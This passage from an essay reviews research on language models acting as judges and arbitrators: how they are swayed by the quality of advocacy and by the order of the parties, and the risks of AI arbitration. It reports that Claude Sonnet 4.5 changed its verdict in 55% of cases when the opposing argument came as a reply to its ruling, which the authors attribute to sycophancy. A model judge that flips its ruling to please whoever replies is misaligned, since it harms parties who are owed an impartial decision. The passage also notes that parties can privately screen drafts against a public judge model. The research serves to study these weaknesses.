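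Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, whereas similar prompts had failed in the war-crimes case. Posner and Saran's post attributes GPT-4o's formalism to its architecture, but Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the instructions also affect how rigidly a model applies the law. If so, whoever writes the instructions is making a choice that the law normally leaves to the judge.

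Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is usually an advantage, but it has a drawback when one model decides many cases. If that model misreads a common contract term, it will probably do so in every case, while the mistakes of many different judges partly cancel out.

### Advocates of different skill

In many appeals the law allows either result, and a judge has to listen to both sides without simply rewarding the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well language models do this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, an extended version of a study released in April 2026. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so the cases have no agreed right answer.

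GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model received the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. It had to decide the case as a court in that country would, not say who had argued better. Twenty judge configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, gave about 24,000 verdicts in all.

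Every advocate argued both sides of every case. If the advocates made no difference, each would therefore win about half of its cases, whatever the judge thought of the law. For two advocates, the measure is

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / (2 × number of trials).

A persuadability of zero means that both advocates won equally often. A value of 0.25 means that one advocate won 75% of the time, and 0.5 means that one always won.

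The advocate had a statistically significant effect on the result with all 20 judges. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These averages are slightly too high because the formula counts any difference in wins, including one due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average.

The largest gap was usually between GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, and GPT-4o, the weakest. The table shows how often the stronger advocate won and the results of two follow-up tests. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the judge first decided from the facts alone and then was given only an argument for the opposite side.

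| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

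The quality of advocacy can therefore change the outcome when the law and facts stay the same. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, a party's chance of winning was 72% on average with the stronger of the two advocates and 28% with the weaker. Self-preference doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-5.1's arguments did about as well when Claude was the judge.

GPT-5 nano had the lowest persuadability score, but follow-up tests suggest that this was because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Reversing the order of the arguments changed more than half of its verdicts, and when it heard only one side, it usually accepted that side's argument. The strongest models mostly kept their own view of the case after a one-sided argument. A low persuadability score can therefore reflect either independent judgment or an inability to assess arguments, and an organiser needs the other tests to tell which.

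In a second version of the one-sided test, the judge could see its earlier ruling, and the opposing argument came as a reply to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time, up from 11% in the first version, while GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy is a particular risk for a service that lets the losing party reply to a draft ruling.

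Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the parties substantially affected the verdicts, beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. The evidence for this is clearer for some models than for others. If a model gives its usual answer with probability c, two separate runs will disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so inconsistency alone could change up to about 15% of verdicts between runs. Reversing the order changed only 11%. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so inconsistency could explain changes in at most about 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18%.

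### What made an argument successful

A better advocate may win by finding a point the other missed, which helps the judge, or by presenting the same points more attractively. To distinguish these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker advocates were losing because they had missed important points, the summary should have helped them catch up.

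The summary helped only a little. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the differences was significant. When GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of themselves that lacked the summary, the copy with the summary won 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge. Legal content therefore made some difference, but most of the gap between advocates must have come from something else, such as how they chose, ordered or expressed their points.

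Some judges' decisions also correlated with the number of points each side made. The side that made more points won 59% of the time when Qwen3 8B judged with reasoning switched on, but only 43% when Gemini 3 Pro judged at its lower reasoning setting. The number of points may not have caused these results, since a strong case may simply offer more to argue. If it does affect decisions, an advocate who knows which model will decide the case can adjust the argument to suit it.

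Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.12. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the model judges put GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The models may have responded to features that people care less about, although two people who disagreed so often are a weak standard for assessing the models.

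### How human judges compare

Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges and leave that to future work. A skilled lawyer presumably helps a client before a human judge too, so their results don't show that models are easier to sway than people. A direct comparison would give human judges the same cases and arguments. About 100 of their rulings on the GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o arguments would be enough to estimate the stronger advocate's win rate to within ten percentage points.

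Research shows that legally irrelevant features, such as sympathy for the defendant in the war-crimes appeal, can influence human judges. Wills cites experimental evidence that the order in which evidence is presented can also affect legal professionals, including judges, in criminal cases. Those experiments used different material, so they can't show whether a model's rulings depend more on order than a judge's would.

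The 15 appeals allow one rough comparison with real courts. For each case, Suttle and Lillis checked whether a model significantly favoured one side across all the arguments it was given. The versions of Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did so in 11 to 13 of the cases, but they favoured the party that had won in court in only 36% to 55% of those, about as often as a coin toss would. In split appeals, at least one real judge also took the losing side, so disagreeing with the court doesn't make the models wrong. But a party couldn't rely on such a model to reach the court's result.

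Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations of legal texts did not match human judgments well and could change when the format of the question changed slightly. This gives each party a reason to try to control the wording.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Harvard Law, 2026) raises an objection that better test results alone wouldn't answer. It argues that fluent text is not enough to make a legal interpretation legitimate, and that supporters of using models to interpret law haven't explained what else is needed. Posner makes the related point that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. He said of a close case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..."

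### Arbitration by AI

In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private decision instead of going to court. Model judges are easier to introduce there because the parties' consent can replace some of the public authority that a court needs. In his lecture, Posner pointed to AI arbitration platforms, including one developed by the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes. AI arbitration is attractive because it is fast and costs much less, so AI may spread in private arbitration before it does in the courts.

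Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, describe Arbitrus.ai, a commercial service that automates the whole arbitration process. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. The saving is easy to check, but the claim about performance comes from the people selling the service. Equal performance is also hard to define, because many disputes have no agreed right answer.

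Even when the arbitrator is cheap, parties still have an incentive to spend money on advocacy. Suppose $1 million is at stake, GPT-5.1 is the judge, and one party relies on arguments by GPT-4o. If the other party switches from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 as its advocate, its average chance of winning rises from about 50% to 72%, which is worth about $220,000. The advantage disappears if both parties buy the stronger advocate. But if the service runs on a publicly available model, a party can also do something that is impossible with a human arbitrator and screen its drafts on the judge in private, as in the detective-story debates.

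Consent offers limited protection when one side writes the contract. A company that chooses the arbitrator for thousands of customers could choose a model that tends to rule in its favour. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models identical cases in which breaking a contract would be economically efficient. One model recommended breaking it 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling a model to act as an attorney made some models more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. Giving advice is a different task from ruling on a dispute, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of model could determine the outcome of some cases in advance. The parties could reduce the problem by naming the model, its version and its instructions in the contract, provided both have a real say in the choice.

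A party that loses in arbitration may have little chance to appeal. Gandall and colleagues rely on the US Federal Arbitration Act, which generally makes agreements to arbitrate binding. Courts can set aside an award under the Act only on narrow grounds such as fraud or evident partiality, and an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is usually not enough. It is unclear whether a measured bias, such as a model's tendency to favour the party it reads about second, would count as partiality.

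This makes any human review before the award more important. A human arbitrator who has to approve a model's draft can check its citations and whether the result follows from the reasoning. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their judges occasionally named a winner that contradicted the reasoning above it. But in a close case, a well-written award for either side could pass both checks. The arbitrator would learn more from two further rulings by the same model, one with the parties in reverse order and one based on the facts without the parties' arguments. If reversing the order changed the winner, as it did in about one in six of GPT-5.1's verdicts, the arbitrator should decide the case without relying on the draft. If only removing the arguments changed the winner, the arbitrator could look for the argument responsible and judge whether it should have affected the result.
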